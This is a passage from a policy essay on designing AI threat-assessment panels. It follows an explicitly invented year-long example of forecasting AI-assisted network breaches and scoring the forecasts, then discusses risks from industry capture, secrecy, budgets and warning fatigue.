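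The last column lists suggestions drawn from the record of forecasts, tests and reviews, but no one has tried them all together. International bodies could adopt some of them without a new treaty. The OPCW's AI group has already recommended continued monitoring, and the mechanism under negotiation for the biological treaty could keep a register from its first year. Hersman thinks a fully joint international center would take too long to negotiate and prefers a network of national centers, starting with the links between the American and British testing institutes.

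### One threat through a year

Suppose a national panel of 15 experts begins work in January 2027, and one entry in its register covers people who use AI agents to break into networks without expert help. Every figure in this example is invented.

The panel first defines the threat in terms that can be counted. Each quarter, investigators examine a random sample of 400 reported breaches and decide, for each one, whether AI agents carried out most of the attack for someone without professional hacking skills. The panel estimates the chance that at least 100 of the year's 1,600 sampled breaches will meet this test. With a fixed sample size, the count does not rise just because more victims report breaches.

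The entry has two indicators. The first is how often the best open-weight model breaks into a simulated company network, with a threshold of five successes in ten attempts in each of two separate batches. The second is the share of sampled breaches that meet the test, with a threshold of 5% in any quarter.

In January the experts hold a Delphi exercise, and their median estimate of the event's probability is 15%. They expect losses of about $3 billion if it happens, which they class as serious. The risk would rate as negligible on the matrix, but the experts' knowledge is weak, since open models have succeeded in only one of ten attempts and nobody has sampled real breaches yet. They therefore move the entry up one band, to high. The public report gives the estimate, the grade and the reasons, while the restricted version also names the tools and criminal groups involved. The government replies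 within 60 days, agreeing to fund monthly tests but refusing to fund security inspections of every hospital because of the cost.

In July a new open-weight model succeeds in six attempts out of ten. This could be luck, so the testers run a second batch the next day and get seven successes. A model that really succeeds 30% of the time would reach five or more successes in about 15% of batches, but in two batches in a row only about 2% of the time. Of the 400 breaches sampled in the second quarter, 12 met the test, up from four in the first. The panel raises its estimate to 35% and issues a warning. The government spends $10 million on faster software updates for public services, as it had agreed to do in January.

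The third-quarter sample, which arrives in October, has 28 cases, or 7%. This passes the second threshold, but investigators could not classify another 100 breaches, so the true share could be from 7% to 32%. The panel raises its estimate to 65%, which is extreme on the matrix. The government now spends $150 million, mostly on outside help for small hospitals and water companies. In November a review of one large hospital breach finds that July's warning reached the hospital's managers but not the company that runs its software. The panel adds software suppliers to its mailing list and asks them to confirm that they have read each warning.

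The fourth quarter adds 64 cases, bringing the year's total to 108. The event has therefore happened, and the panel can score its estimates in January 2028.

| Estimate made in | Latest sample | Median estimate | Grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None | 15% | High, after adjustment | 0.72 |
| July | 3% | 35% | High | 0.42 |
| October | 7% | 65% | Extreme | 0.12 |

Only the October estimate scored better than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25. The grade was also less informative than the probability, because it stayed at "high" from January to July while the estimate more than doubled. The July warning was still useful, because 92 of the 108 cases came in the second half of the year.

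One poor score could be bad luck. If the panel gave 20 threats a 15% chance each, it would expect about three to occur. If seven occurred, it would have good reason to think its estimates were too low, because seven or more would occur only about 2% of the time if the estimates were accurate. The 2% figure assumes the threats are independent, but a single jump in AI progress could bring about several at once.

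Successful prevention also distorts the scores. If the measures taken in October had stopped ten more of the sampled breaches, the total would have been 98 and the forecast event would not have happened. The estimate of 65% would then have scored 0.42 instead of 0.12, even though the panel's advice had worked. The panel should therefore also forecast things the government is not trying to prevent, such as how well open models will do in the next test, and give those scores more weight.

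### Where the design could fail

Industry could gain too much influence over the assessment. Companies would supply much of the evidence, and under Hersman's plan they would also lend staff and help govern the center. A company that sells closed models benefits when officials conclude that models anyone can download are dangerous, and the entry on AI agents depends partly on tests of such downloadable models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls for more thought about the long-term effects of how people now talk about managing AI risk. These concerns are a reason to use testers with no stake in the result and to keep seconded staff from grading threats that affect their employer's rivals. If a judgement relies only on a company's own claims, the panel should mark its knowledge as weak.

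Governments can do more damage, because they can shut the body down or dismiss its members, as the Department of Homeland Security did with its advisory committees in January 2025. A law gives better protection than a minister's order, but the counterproliferation committee was created by law and still ended when its term ran out. A budget fixed for several years would help. It would also help if the legislature or a scientific academy appointed a few members, because the government would have more trouble silencing them, though it could still ignore them.

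Secrecy would limit who could take part. Hersman expects that only a few people from AI companies would ever get security clearance, and that they would all be US citizens, although many AI researchers are not. The law can also discourage companies from reporting what they find. Export rules bar them from sharing some findings that could help others build weapons, and a company that reports one through the wrong channel risks civil penalties or prosecution. Competition law may deter rivals from pooling what they know. A 2015 law protected companies that shared cyber threat information, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Egan and colleagues found that Congress had still not renewed it a month later. Any new body would need similar legal protections for companies in place before it opened.

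Too much secrecy within government is also harmful. Egan and colleagues recall that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that agencies had the relevant intelligence but had not put it together. CSET adds that other countries may misread a government that hides what its companies' models can do. CSET accepts temporary silence about new capabilities while officials work out a response, which is reasonable if somebody sets an end date.

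The process itself would be cheap by national security standards. Egan and colleagues budget $34.2 million a year for 100 staff at CAISI, or $342,000 each, so 20 analysts would cost just under $7 million. The tests cost more than the analysts. Egan and colleagues propose a full CAISI budget of $59.2 million, and Rosen and Covino ask for at least $84 million, but the center received only $10–20 million in fiscal 2025. In the earlier worked model, raising the cost of the process from $20 million to $84 million a year would move the break-even point from a yearly chance of about 0.8% to about 1.2%. The $84 million figure overstates the cost of the process, because CAISI would do much else with the money.

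Warning fatigue is a greater danger than the budget. If the register has 20 threats with two indicators each, measured monthly, the panel would receive 480 readings a year. If 1% of them wrongly passed their threshold, it would issue about five false warnings a year. Requiring a second, independent measurement to confirm each warning would reduce that to about one in 20 years. The actual improvement would be smaller, because a badly designed test can produce the same error twice, and a correct reading can still concern a threat that never materialises. The panel should publish the number of false warnings every year and drop any indicator that keeps producing them.

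The design also cannot force anyone to act on a warning. A minister can fulfil a duty to reply and still do nothing. It would help if somebody outside the panel checked a year later what had happened, as the audit office did with the counterproliferation committee. *World at Risk*, the 2008 report of a US commission on unconventional weapons, did this for an earlier panel's advice on keeping Russian weapons scientists from selling their skills. It reported considerable successes that were hard to measure, and found that the government had since ended one of two programmes and cut funding for the other. Officials who still thought the danger serious could at least see from this what the government had stopped doing.
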